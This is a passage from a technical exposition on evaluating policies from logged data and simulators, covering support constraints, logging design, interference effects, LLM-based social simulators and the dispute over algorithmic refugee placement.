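Looking at subgroups made a large difference. For chloride, the method rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses, compared with 1 of 46 using only the ordinary worst-case bounds. The researchers also found that directly comparing simulated and recorded averages could mislead. In one example, the simulator looked more accurate in a case where the test rejected it than in one where it did not.

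Off-policy evaluation suits a simulator's most common actions, and if the simulator fails on those, there is good reason to distrust its predictions for rare actions. Passing is weak evidence that its predictions are right, especially for a policy that differs greatly from the logged behaviour.

### Keeping the policy close to the log

Developers can avoid much of the problem by limiting what the search may choose. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies. The strictest bans every action that the old policy never took in the same circumstances. This makes the ordinary estimates valid again, but it also rules out an excellent action that the log lacks, even if the log has many records of similar actions for similar people. Whoever runs the policy also has to check each decision against the old policy and, after several rounds of retraining, against all the earlier policies.

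Another remedy is to fill the gaps with predictions, as the doubly robust estimator does for type A. Sachdeva and colleagues found it particularly effective to limit how often, on average, a policy may take unrecorded actions. They call this average frequency the *support divergence*. It equals 1 minus the average weight, so analysts can estimate it from the log. At the job centre with no coaching of type A, it is 0.5.

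Developers can also limit the weights directly. Suppose the centre coached 1 per cent of type A clients and the developers allow no weight above 10. The new policy can then coach at most 10 per cent of them. If it treats type B as before, it raises the overall job rate by about 0.45 points, less than a tenth of the 4.95 points gained by coaching all of type A.

*Pessimistic* training ranks policies by the lower end of their range instead of by their estimate. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) does this with a generalised form of the empirical Bernstein inequality. A policy that relies on missing or thin records ranks lower as a result, and training selects it only if its value looks good even at the lower end of the range.

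Suppose the centre has never coached type A and the developers use worst-case bounds. Type A's job rate under coaching could be as low as zero, so they keep sending type A letters and coach all of type B. This policy is worth 0.40, barely above the old policy's 0.395 and 5 points below the 0.45 from coaching everyone. If they accept the smoothness assumption with L at 0.15, coaching gives type A a job rate of at least 0.35, above the 0.30 from letters, so pessimistic training would lead to coaching everyone. How much is lost through caution therefore depends heavily on which assumptions the agency is willing to defend.

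*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applied worst-case training to a risk score for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, and flags anyone above a fixed cut-off as a violence risk. An experiment had randomised whether a judge saw the score, but fixed rules determined the score itself, so nobody in the data could have received a different one. The researchers searched for new rules that would be unlikely to do worse than the existing ones.

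The method could safely flag fewer people if new violent offences were given a low enough weight, but it kept the existing rule if the weight was high. It also kept the existing rule for the overall recommendation on whether to require cash bail, because the data were too noisy to justify a change. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent offence. Keeping the existing rule here does not show that it was the best one.

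Khan and colleagues found that ranges calculated with Ben-Michael and colleagues' method were 40 to 50 per cent wider than their own. The extra width helps guarantee safety when a search compares many policies, but is unnecessary for evaluating a single policy fixed in advance.

The study of tool selection proposes a simpler safeguard, which uses the new policy's action only where the log covers both that action and the old policy's, and otherwise keeps the old action. In 15 runs on public data, the most cautious version never certified a policy as an improvement. For the job centre without coached type A clients, the only change the safeguard would allow is switching type B clients to letters, which the log shows to be harmful.

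### Collecting the missing records

Observing outcomes is better than relying on caution or assumptions, and the centre may not need many of them. They have to come from coaching, because sending more letters to type A clients would not show how well coaching works for them. Suppose the centre has never coached type A clients and now coaches 200 of the 5,000, chosen at random. Their job rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the true benefit over letters is 10 points, the centre would have an 88 per cent chance of showing that coaching is better, using a one-sided 5 per cent test. The simulator's prediction of 0.60 would be nearly six standard errors above the true rate of 0.40.

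An agency that plans to evaluate new policies can choose the probabilities of its actions with that in mind. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the choice that minimises the error of plain weighting for yes-or-no outcomes. If the target policy π and the success rates μ are known, the logging policy should take each action with a probability proportional to

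π(a|x) √μ(a, x).

The evaluation needs more records of actions that the target policy takes frequently. It also needs more records of actions with high success rates, because each success contributes a full weight to the estimate. If the target policy always takes the same action for each kind of person, as the job centre's policy does, the best way to evaluate only that policy is to run it.

An agency usually has several candidate policies. Douglas and colleagues show that it should then replace π in the formula with the square root of the average of π² over the candidates. If the centre is equally interested in coaching all type A clients and in sending them all letters, the formula gives coaching a probability of 54 per cent. If the agency knows nothing about the candidates or the success rates, choosing all actions with equal probability protects best against the worst case.

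Collecting data by choosing every action with equal probability is wasteful when there are many actions. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the target policy chose among the 10 best. A log of 1,000 decisions spread over the 10 recommendations with the highest predicted success was as informative as 100,000 decisions spread over all 10,000.

A simulator could supply these predictions, which is safer than using it to evaluate the policy. If the design gives some probability to every action that the target policy might take, errors in the predictions make the later estimate noisier but don't bias it. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving uncertain predictions towards the average for each kind of person, so that the simulator's noise doesn't determine the design.

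Very small probabilities are a bad compromise. Douglas and colleagues give a probability above which including an action is certain to reduce the error of plain weighting. For coaching type A, it is about 1 in 2,000, or two or three clients in the whole log. Below roughly that level, coaching nobody would give a smaller typical error, because an occasional weight of several thousand adds more error than a steady bias. But the centre would then learn nothing about coaching type A, and it collected the data to learn about that.

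An *adaptive experiment* changes its assignment probabilities as results arrive, so that more people get what seems to work for them. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) propose using a completed randomised trial to decide whether such an experiment is worthwhile. They apply the doubly robust estimator to the trial data to estimate the value of several adaptive policies, then compare these policies with fixed assignment.

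In simulated trials of 3,000 people, adaptive policies did much better than fixed assignment when different people needed different treatments. When one treatment was slightly better for everyone, with success rates of 60 and 55 per cent, giving everyone that treatment was enough. The researchers also ran the adaptive policies in a simulator that used the same success rates that had generated the trial data, so they describe this as a best case. The estimates from the trial treat each policy as fixed, but an adaptive policy keeps changing as it learns.

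An adaptive experiment can also produce a poor log. If early results make coaching look bad for type A, the experiment may reduce the probability of coaching them to 1 per cent, leaving the next evaluation with as little evidence as before. The centre can prevent this by setting a minimum probability. With a minimum of 10 per cent for coaching type A, a log of 10,000 clients would have an effective sample size of at least 1,300 for the policy in the example, provided letters to type B stay at 20 per cent or more.

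## When people and markets respond to the policy

A small trial can show how well coaching works for type A clients when the job centre coaches only a few of them. If the centre then coaches all of them, employers, other job seekers and the clients themselves may react, and the recorded outcomes may no longer apply.

### Clients who compete for the same jobs

Suppose a town has 1,000 similar job seekers and 400 vacancies, and employers fill all 400 whatever the job centre does. The centre tosses a coin for each client and coaches 500 of them. Coaching makes a client 1.5 times as likely to get a job as an uncoached one. In the log, 240 of the coached clients (48 per cent) and 160 of the others (32 per cent) find work.

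This log has known propensities, full overlap and no confounding. Weighting the outcomes gives an estimated value of 0.48 for coaching everyone, 8 points above the current 0.40, with a standard error of 2 points. But if the centre coaches everyone, no client has an advantage over the others. The real gain is zero because employers still hire 400 people.

The error is larger if few clients were coached. If the centre had coached only 100 of the 1,000 clients, 57 per cent of those 100 would have found work, and the estimated gain from coaching everyone would be 17 points.

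In this town, an outcome depends on both the client's own action a and the share s of clients who get coaching, so we should write it as Y(a, s). If a log was collected at one share, we can use it to estimate the average of Y(coaching, s) for that share only, however many records it contains.

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that offered job placement help to young, educated job seekers in France. Eight months later, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. Part of that gain came at the expense of eligible job seekers who did not get the help, especially in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

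### Prices, queues and people who change to qualify

Competition for jobs is one of several ways a policy's scale changes its outcome. A rent subsidy for a few families doesn't change rents, but the same subsidy for half the tenants in a city may raise them. If the job centre doubles the number of clients it coaches without hiring staff, each client gets half the time or waits twice as long.

People may also change what they do, or what they report, to qualify. Suppose the original job centre adopts its new policy and uses a questionnaire to tell the types apart, and 1,000 type B clients learn which answers lead to coaching, so that 6,000 people claim 5,000 places. If the centre draws lots, type A clients lose about 83 jobs and the type B claimants gain about 42, so the policy's true gain falls from 200 jobs to 158. The log contains no sign of this behaviour, because type B clients were more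 likely than type A clients to get coaching under the old programme.

### Old logs and late outcomes

A log also describes the past, and conditions may have changed since it was recorded. If the mix of clients has changed, the analyst can reweight the records. For example, if type A has grown from half of all clients to 70 per cent, giving type A records more weight raises the new policy's estimated gain from 2 points to 4.4. But reweighting old records will not reveal a change in how people respond. Coaching in interview technique, for instance, may help less if employers have started to screen applications with software. Estimating the gain separately for each period of the log may show such a trend, though each estimate will be less precise.

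Some outcomes can occur after the log ends. The French gains were transitory, so a log that ended after eight months would have supported the programme. The estimate would have been right about employment at that point but misleading about whether it lasted. Waiting for later outcomes means relying on older decisions. If success means having a job after three years, even the most recent usable decision is three years old.

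### Randomising whole areas or periods

To measure crowding, an agency has to vary the share of people who get help from one market to another. Crépon and colleagues randomly set the share of job seekers to be helped at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in each of 235 labour markets, then chose individuals at random within each market. This design lets an agency compare people without help in a market where many others received it with people in a market where nobody did. In the invented town, 32 per cent of uncoached clients found work, against 40 per cent in an otherwise identical town without coaching, and this 8-point loss cancels out the coached clients' 8-point gain.

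Off-policy evaluation still works on such data if the analyst treats each market as one case and the share of people helped as its action, but this leaves far fewer cases. If the five shares were equally likely, only about 47 of the 235 French markets would match a policy of helping everyone.

Suppose the job centre's 10,000 clients live in 20 towns of equal size, whose job rates vary for local reasons with a standard deviation of 5 points. Coaching everyone in ten towns and nobody in the other ten would measure the effect with a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 if the centre tossed a coin for each client. With ten times as many clients in the same towns, the standard error would still be 2.3. Spreading those 100,000 clients over 200 towns would reduce it to 0.8. The towns also have to be far enough apart that their residents rarely compete for the same jobs.

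An agency with only one market can randomise by period instead, for example by picking a policy at random each week. Clients coached in one week may take vacancies in the next, so one week's policy can affect the next week's results. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare. *Policy Evaluation for Temporal and/or Spatial Dependent Experiments* (2022) addresses experiments with dependence over time, across areas or both.

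Much of the work on estimators for this setting concerns two-sided markets such as ride-hailing, where a platform matches drivers with passengers. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) separates the effect of a new policy into two parts. Write r(1, S) and r(0, S) for the outcome under the new and old policies when the market is in state S, and S(1) and S(0) for the states that each policy would lead to. Averaged over areas and periods, the effect is

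E[ r(1, S(0)) − r(0, S(0)) ] + E[ r(1, S(1)) − r(1, S(0)) ].

The first term is the immediate effect, and the second is the carryover from earlier use of the policy. Suppose a bonus for drivers raises rides in one area from 100 to 110 an hour while drivers are spread out as usual. After a day of bonuses, other areas have run short of drivers and the average is 103 rides an hour. The immediate effect is +10, the carryover is −7, and the platform gains 3 rides an hour. The paper leaves estimating the two parts separately to future research.

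Most off-policy methods ignore effects between areas, according to *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences* (2024). Some newer ones use a *mean-field* model, in which each area's outcome depends on a summary of what happens in the others. The analyst must specify this summary in advance, which is hard when nobody knows how the effects spread. A simple average of neighbouring areas would be a poor summary if nearly all the extra drivers came from one of them.

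### A tax with one logged history

Some policies apply to everyone at once. If all taxpayers in a country face the same tax schedule, a year of records from millions of people counts as only one observation of a tax policy. A new schedule matches none of the past observations, which is the most extreme form of the missing-records problem. Comparing years with different schedules helps little if wages, prices and employment also changed.

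*The AI Economist* (2020) gives the difficulty of experimenting with real taxes as a reason to use simulation. A longer paper with the same title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), describes a small simulated world in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A simulated planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. The agents learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with work.

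The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that gives the best tax rates for a simpler economy. With four agents, the learned taxes produced 8 per cent more welfare, by one measure, than the formula did, and a 12 per cent higher product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the two methods gave very similar results.

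The simulation also shows why ordinary records can mislead. Saez's formula requires the elasticity of income, a measure of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard regression on the simulated agents' taxes and incomes gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to interactions between agents. When the planner raised the tax rate on high incomes, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials. Prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, even though their incomes were too low to be taxed at that rate.

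Agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in total, while someone who earns 40 and then 280 pays only 80. The learned schedule also had high rates in the middle brackets. The researchers did not see this behaviour under a stylised version of the US federal tax, whose rates rise with income.

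Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the *Lucas critique*, the objection that past data do not show how people will respond to a new policy. Their agents do adapt to each new tax, but their responses depend on an assumed utility function, perfect self-interest and the rules of an invented world, none of which the researchers checked against outside data. The best tax schedule also varied with the number of agents and with which of them started near the resources, so no single schedule is likely to carry over to a real economy. The reported gains are therefore simulator scores, and the researchers describe the results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise does not endorse using its learned policies in actual policymaking.

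### Testing a behavioural model against a social experiment

Developers can put a model of how people respond to a harder test by fitting it without any data from the new policy, then using it to predict the result of an experiment. Todd and Wolpin (2003) did this in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments began in the autumn of 1998.

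Todd and Wolpin modelled a couple who decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model to families in control villages and to families in programme villages before the payments began. None of these families had received a school subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin had to estimate how families respond to money from child wages, which differed with age, sex and distance from a city. They could use wages because a child who attends school gives up a wage, and a subsidy changes the same trade-off.

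The table shows the results for children aged 12 to 15. The predicted effects are ranges over three groups of families, and the experimental effects are ranges over three ways of calculating them.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Effect of the subsidy, predicted | 6.4 to 10.1 points | 7.7 to 10.8 points |
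| Effect of the subsidy, experiment | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |

The attendance forecasts are within a percentage point of the actual rates, but this is partly luck, since the actual rates come from 223 girls and 262 boys and have standard errors of nearly 3 points. The model also underpredicted attendance without the subsidy by 4.7 points for girls and 3.7 for boys in the control villages in 1998, so some of its errors cancelled out. For boys, the predicted effect of the subsidy was clearly larger than the experimental one. These figures cover only landless families. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the experimental effect for boys was larger and similar to that for girls, so the model may have done better than the table suggests.

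This is still much stronger evidence than a good fit to past behaviour, because the model predicted the response to a policy that nobody in its data had experienced. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), used the same approach.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare subsidies that the experiment had not tested. Paying only for grade 6 and above, at 1.43 times the original rates, would cost about the same per family and increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter. Paying only for those grades at the original rates would lose about 30 per cent of the original gain. Most children finish grade 5 anyway, but money for a younger child helps the family keep an older one in school. An evaluation that treated each child as a separate case would miss this effect.

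The model leaves out the labour market. If many children leave work for school, employers may raise child wages, which would draw some of them back to work. In a simulation where child wages rose by 25 per cent, girls kept 85 per cent of the gain in schooling and boys 69 per cent. Todd and Wolpin chose 25 per cent as an illustration because they did not know how employers would respond. The experiment compared whole villages over a short period, so it may not have captured slower changes in wages.

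The model was also less accurate over long periods. Its predictions of attendance at ages 12 to 15 without the subsidy were 6 to 10 points too low when it started from a couple's circumstances at marriage, compared with 0 to 5 points when it started from their circumstances the previous year.

### What simulated societies are compared with

Simulators built on language models can represent many people who influence one another, which individual records cannot. But developers usually test these simulators against past behaviour, and two prominent examples from 2026 include no test like Todd and Wolpin's.

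Huang and colleagues compared the simulated users in PolicySim, the social media simulator introduced earlier, with real users' posts and actions. The trained model chose the same type of action as the real user 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent before training. They also simulated opinion on abortion law after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The average simulated opinion followed the course they expected, but they did not compare it with measured opinion.

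They then searched for a better recommendation policy. The one they found raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4 to 56 per cent and reduced toxicity, while a separate policy for limiting posts' visibility cut the share of misinformed users from 40 to 24 per cent. All these changes happened in the simulator. The real data show what people posted, but the comparison does not test how they would have behaved if the platform had shown them something else. The platform could test this by randomly varying what it shows to separate communities rather than individual users, because posts spread from one user to the next.

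*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with real data more broadly, in seven case studies. In one, 300 simulated manufacturing firms answered a monthly business survey, and the researchers compared the result with the official US index. Over 32 months after the language model's knowledge cutoff, the average error was 0.892 points, almost the same as the 0.894 from predicting no change from the previous month. The simulation correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for a proxy for market forecasts, a difference of only about two months.

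The no-change forecast does not model firms or policies, yet it was almost exactly as accurate as the simulator. A small forecasting error is therefore poor evidence that a simulator can predict how firms would respond to a tariff or a subsidy. Other matches between simulated and real data were not fully independent. In the case study on car sales, the researchers adjusted the simulated market shares using the same registration data they compared them with.

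The case study on Chinese drug procurement comes closest to evaluating a policy. It simulates the government, drug companies and hospitals for 325 drugs and compares the simulated winning bidders with the real ones. The full model scored 0.790 out of 1 for agreement with the real winners, only 0.006 more than an older model in which only the companies made strategic decisions. But median social welfare was 27 per cent higher in the full model. Two models can therefore match the real winners almost equally well and still give very different estimates of the welfare a set of decisions produces, and we cannot tell from the record of winners which estimate is right.

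Zhang and colleagues' system can copy a simulation midway, change one condition and compare the two versions, but they say the differences are internal to the simulation and that claims about real effects need external validation.

### Simulated people who change between conditions

Such a comparison may be unfair even inside a simulator. In a real randomised experiment, the two groups are alike before the treatment begins. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not always true when a language model plays the participants, even if both conditions start with the same description of the same person.

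A description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in its prompt, including the treatment. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks generally, it may play someone less active. Write L for the description, X for the person's other traits and a for the treatment. The average simulated response is

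Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L),

whereas a randomised experiment would use P(x | L), the same mix of traits under both treatments. The difference between conditions therefore combines the effect of the treatment with a change in who is responding, much as an unrecorded motive can distort a real log.

In the earlier version of the job centre, half of type A clients are motivated, and coaching leads to work for 50 per cent of the motivated clients and 30 per cent of the others. Suppose a language model, given a record that a client accepted coaching, simulates a motivated client 70 per cent of the time. The simulated job rate with coaching will be 44 per cent instead of 40 per cent, even if the model's job rates for both kinds of client are exactly right.

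Lin and colleagues tested for the problem by asking simulated people about things that the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Different answers under the two treatments suggest that the simulated population has shifted. They tested models from several families in three settings: an opinion survey that opened with one of two leading statements, conversations in which an assistant spoke well or badly of a book, and similar conversations about a film. Most models produced a shift, but its size depended heavily on the model and the setting. In the film setting, the two models that the researchers expected to be weakest at inferring context produced very little shift, so better models may not solve the problem.

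Small differences between the two conditions may be due to chance. The researchers ran most models 30 times per person in each condition. With that many runs, the measured rates of a yes-or-no trait with a 50% probability would differ by about 10 percentage points on average, even if the underlying probability were the same in both conditions.

They address this by describing the simulated person in more detail. After a first round, they ask the person further questions under both treatments, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the description used in both. They then restart the experiment and repeat the process until the answers to the control questions are similar enough. In the survey setting, this steadily reduced the shift for most models, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. In the conversations, it worked for many combinations of model and topic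 but made little difference for others, mostly those using the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

Adding questions about region, income, education and marital status made the shift worse for several models in the survey, while adding questions about religion and others closely related to the topic reduced it. Developers who describe simulated clients only by standard demographics may therefore increase the bias. A simulated effect can also be wrong even after it has settled. Lin and colleagues tested whether the two simulated groups were comparable, but did not test whether the effect matched the one in real people.

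## The dispute over gains from algorithmic refugee placement

Refugee placement is a rare case in which almost every step of the check has been public. Researchers optimised a placement policy against a fitted model of outcomes and reported large gains. Critics argued that such gains can be an illusion. The researchers then reweighted records of real placements, and later reported a randomised trial.

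### How the algorithm places families

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose a town or city for each refugee family without relatives in the country. In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed making this choice with an algorithm. For each location, it fits a model that predicts a newcomer's chance of finding work there from characteristics such as age, education, language and country of origin. It then combines the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member finds work. If two adults have independent chances of 30 and 20 per cent, the family's chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. Finally, it matches families to locations to maximise the average of these family chances, while sending each location as many families as it actually received.

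Because of that limit, the algorithm can't send everyone to the strongest job market. It can raise expected employment only if location affects some people's chances of work more than others'. Suppose two towns can each take one refugee. One refugee has a 50 per cent chance of work in the first town and 30 per cent in the second, while the other has 40 and 35 per cent. Sending the first refugee to the first town and the other to the second gives 0.85 expected jobs, and the reverse gives 0.70. If the other refugee's chances were 40 and 20 per cent, both placements would give 0.70, so an algorithm couldn't improve the result.

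The American data covered 33,782 working-age refugees who arrived between 2011 and 2016. For 919 of the last arrivals, whom the agency could have sent anywhere, employment after 90 days was 34 per cent under the actual placements and an estimated 48 per cent under the algorithm's. In Switzerland, the algorithm would have raised third-year employment from 15 to an estimated 26 per cent for 888 people who arrived in 2013. Both are direct-method estimates from the same models used to choose the placements. The test refugees were not in the training data, but this does little to make the estimates more reliable, because nobody observed how most of those refugees would have done in the locations the algorithm selected.

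Bansak and colleagues wrote that the algorithm should ideally go through a randomised trial. The Immigration Policy Lab was less guarded in its public announcement, *Harnessing Big Data to Improve Refugee Resettlement*, writing that the algorithm "could deliver dramatic improvements at almost no cost".

### The critique

In February 2026 Bastani and colleagues argued that scores of this kind are untrustworthy even when analysts take the usual precautions. In their survey of *Management Science*, 25 of the 53 papers that relied on a model's predictions defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, 19 its stability on resampled data and 7 its calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. None used data from a randomised trial. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none of these accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers one journal and only papers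 that claimed an improvement, so these proportions may differ elsewhere.

Their two theoretical examples, which appeared earlier in outline, show why the defences fail. In the straight-line example, the outcome rises to a peak of y at treatment level t₀, then falls to zero at the maximum level of 1. With treatment levels chosen uniformly at random, least squares through the origin gives a line with slope

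β = E[t f(t)] / E[t²] = (1 + t₀) y / 2,

where f(t) is the true outcome. The line is highest at t = 1, where the true outcome is zero, so the entire predicted value is bias. Yet if t₀ is at least one half, the line's mean squared error is no more than (1 − t₀) y² / 3. As the peak moves closer to the maximum, this error shrinks towards zero while the bias grows towards y. An analyst could therefore demand any level of average accuracy short of perfection and still accept a completely false gain.

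Sample splitting doesn't help, because a line fitted to other records would have the same slope. Bastani and colleagues accept that the sudden drop is artificial, but they expect similar errors whenever a simple model is used to describe many combinations of people and places. Such a model will overrate some combinations and underrate others, and the matching will pick the overrated ones.

In the refugee version of the regularisation example, there are two towns, A and B, and nearly all past refugees went to B. A refugee's outcome is b times a personal characteristic x in both towns, but the penalty on large coefficients makes the model predict only half that effect in A. As in the coaching version described earlier, the policy sends everyone with a negative x to the rarely used option, here A, and the model overrates the policy by about 0.2b.

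A second model fitted to separate records would make the same error and seem to confirm the false gain. Bastani and colleagues can prove that a bias of about 0.13b persists as the dataset grows, provided that refugees in town A become rarer as it does.

This example overstates the danger for refugee placement in one respect, because it lets the policy send half of all refugees to A, a town that previously took almost none. If A could take only its usual 1 per cent, the policy would send the 1 per cent with the lowest x, and the bias would fall to about 0.013b. But a real programme has dozens of small locations, and the errors could add up.

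### A simulation in which no placement could help

Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of the American programme to see how large the bias might be with realistic limits. It had 43 locations, 33,000 refugees for training and 1,000 for testing, with characteristics drawn from the published distributions. Each person's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so no matching could raise the expected employment rate, as in the two-town example where both placements gave 0.70.

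The kind of model used in 2018, boosted decision trees fitted separately for each location, still produced the false gain of around 60 per cent mentioned earlier. Penalised logistic regression and random forests produced smaller false gains. Bastani and colleagues also tested a check that another team had used for a similar American placement tool. The check re-evaluates the chosen placements with models fitted to resampled training data. It reproduced the whole false gain with logistic regression and left a large part of it with boosted trees. It removed most of the false gain with random forests, but the researchers warn that random forests still had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

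The simulation shows that the 2018 evaluation method can produce a large apparent gain where none exists. Its designers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the 2018 gain was false. The simulation may also exaggerate the problem. In it, model errors alone produced an apparent gain of about 60 per cent, while the model-based gain on the real American data was only about 40 per cent. The original models were therefore probably less prone to this bias than the simulated ones.

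### The reply

Bastani and colleagues shared their critique privately before publishing it, and Bansak and colleagues responded by evaluating their algorithm on real American placements. The reply, dated May 2026, uses two datasets. One consists of the original models and placements for refugees who arrived between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016. The other covers all of 2016 and uses newer models.

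The reply compares the model's own score with three estimates that use real outcomes: self-normalised weighting, the doubly robust estimator and a "local" version of the latter. The local version replaces each location's propensity with the share of people, among those the algorithm would send there, whom the agency actually sent there. Some analyses also pool all locations that took less than 1 per cent of refugees, so the algorithm chooses only the pool and the location within it is random. In "online" placement, the algorithm has to place each family without information about later arrivals.

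The table shows estimated gains, in percentage points, over the actual employment rate, which was 33.7 per cent in the original data and 34.2 per cent in the updated data. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent interval includes or touches zero.

| Data and placement | Small locations | Propensities | Model's score | Weighting | Doubly robust | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, offline | Separate | Location shares | 13.2 | 14.2* | 9.6* | 10.8 |
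| Original, offline | Pooled | Location shares | 12.5 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Original, offline | Separate | Estimated | 13.2 | 13.0 | 11.0* | 10.8 |
| Original, offline | Pooled | Estimated | 12.5 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 14.7 |
| Updated, offline | Separate | Location shares | 8.4 | 4.3* | 8.5* | 8.6 |
| Updated, online | Separate | Location shares | 6.8 | 8.9* | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Updated, offline | Pooled | Location shares | 7.8 | 1.6* | 7.1 | 10.1 |
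| Updated, online | Pooled | Location shares | 6.5 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Updated, offline | Separate | Estimated | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Updated, online | Separate | Estimated | 6.8 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 8.0 |

All 30 estimates based on real outcomes are positive, and 23 have intervals clearly above zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original results "were not driven by winner's curse bias". The table supports only the weaker conclusion that the algorithm probably helps. The 30 estimates are based on largely the same refugees, and four of the local estimates are duplicates because the local version ignores the propensities.

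### Why the reply can't settle the size of the gain

The intervals are very wide. On the original data, with location shares and no pooling, weighting gives an interval of −0.4 to 28.8 points, and the doubly robust estimator gives the interval reported earlier, −4.5 to 23.6. The weighted estimate is about as precise as a simple average over 45 people. On the updated data, the same weighting method gives an interval of −7.0 to 15.7.

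The number of locations explains most of this. If a new policy sends a share q(a) of people to location a, and the old programme sent anyone there with probability π₀(a), then

E[w²] = Σₐ q(a) / π₀(a).

The algorithm keeps each location's share unchanged, so every term in the sum is 1 and the sum equals the number of locations, 43. The effective sample size is therefore about 1/43 of the number of people in the log, however good the placements are. For the 1,000 test refugees in the critics' simulation, that is about 23 people, too few for weighting to have revealed the false gain in any one test.

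The doubly robust estimator tests the claim about the winner's curse most directly, because it estimates the model's error. On the original data, it lowers the model's estimated gain of 13.2 points by 3.6, with an interval from a reduction of 17.7 to an increase of 10.4. The model may have underestimated the gain, or the entire gain may have been false. This is not clear evidence of bias, but the data are too noisy to rule it out.

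The results also differ in ways that are hard to explain except by chance. Pooling restricts the algorithm's choices and, according to the reply, may bias the estimate downwards. On the original data, pooling slightly lowers the model's score, as expected, but raises the doubly robust estimate from 9.6 to 14.6. Online placement has less information than offline placement, yet its doubly robust estimate is higher in all three comparisons.

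The local version's intervals are narrower in most of the analyses, but partly misleading. Suppose a log of 2,000 people includes a town that takes 2 per cent of them. The algorithm would send 40 people there, each of whom had a 2 per cent chance of having gone there anyway, so in about 45 per cent of such logs none of the 40 did. The local version then keeps the model's prediction for that town, with no correction and no added uncertainty. The ordinary doubly robust estimator makes up for these gaps on average, because it gives each match a weight of 50. When there is only one match, the local version gives it a weight of 40, so its estimate tends to stay too close to the predictions of the model it is supposed to check.

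### Were the old placements as good as random?

The reply's argument holds only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the agency's past placements were unrelated to job prospects. This is much more believable here than for most caseworker decisions. As Bansak and colleagues explained in 2018, placement officers choose a location before a family arrives, without interviewing anyone, and the data include the characteristics the officers see. According to the reply, the team also checked the data and talked to the agency.

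The propensities are less certain. Using each location's overall share assumes that everyone had the same chance of going there, but officers mainly followed available capacity, which can change during the year. Some locations also couldn't take people with severe medical conditions or speakers of certain languages, so for those people the true propensity was zero. The estimated propensities may capture some of these differences. Using them moves the doubly robust estimate for offline placement on the updated data only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. That analysis, with an interval from 3.1 to 14.0, is probably the reply's best evidence for a gain. For online placement, the same change raises the estimate from 11.3 to 19.7, with an interval from 0.4 to 39.0.

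The reply also assumes no interference, meaning that one person's placement doesn't affect another's outcome. The algorithm keeps the number of people in each town fixed but changes who they are. If it sends many speakers of one language to the same town, they may help each other find work or compete for the same few jobs. The old placements can't show what would happen at concentrations that never occurred. The intervals also ignore that families move together.

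### Whether regularisation makes a model cautious

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the winner's curse because regularisation pulls high predictions towards the average. If a model detects real differences between locations but underestimates them, its placements may do better than predicted. But regularisation can also make the predictions for chosen placements too high, as the critics' example shows.

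Suppose that speaking English raises the chance of work from 30 to 50 per cent in every location. A model for a large town learns this correctly. A model for a small town has few records, so regularisation shrinks the difference and it predicts 35 and 45 per cent. If each town has one place and only one of two refugees speaks English, the algorithm sends the English speaker to the large town and the other refugee to the small one, for a predicted total of 0.85 jobs. The true total is 0.80 whichever way they are placed. Neither model overstates the effect of English, but comparing their predictions produces a false gain.

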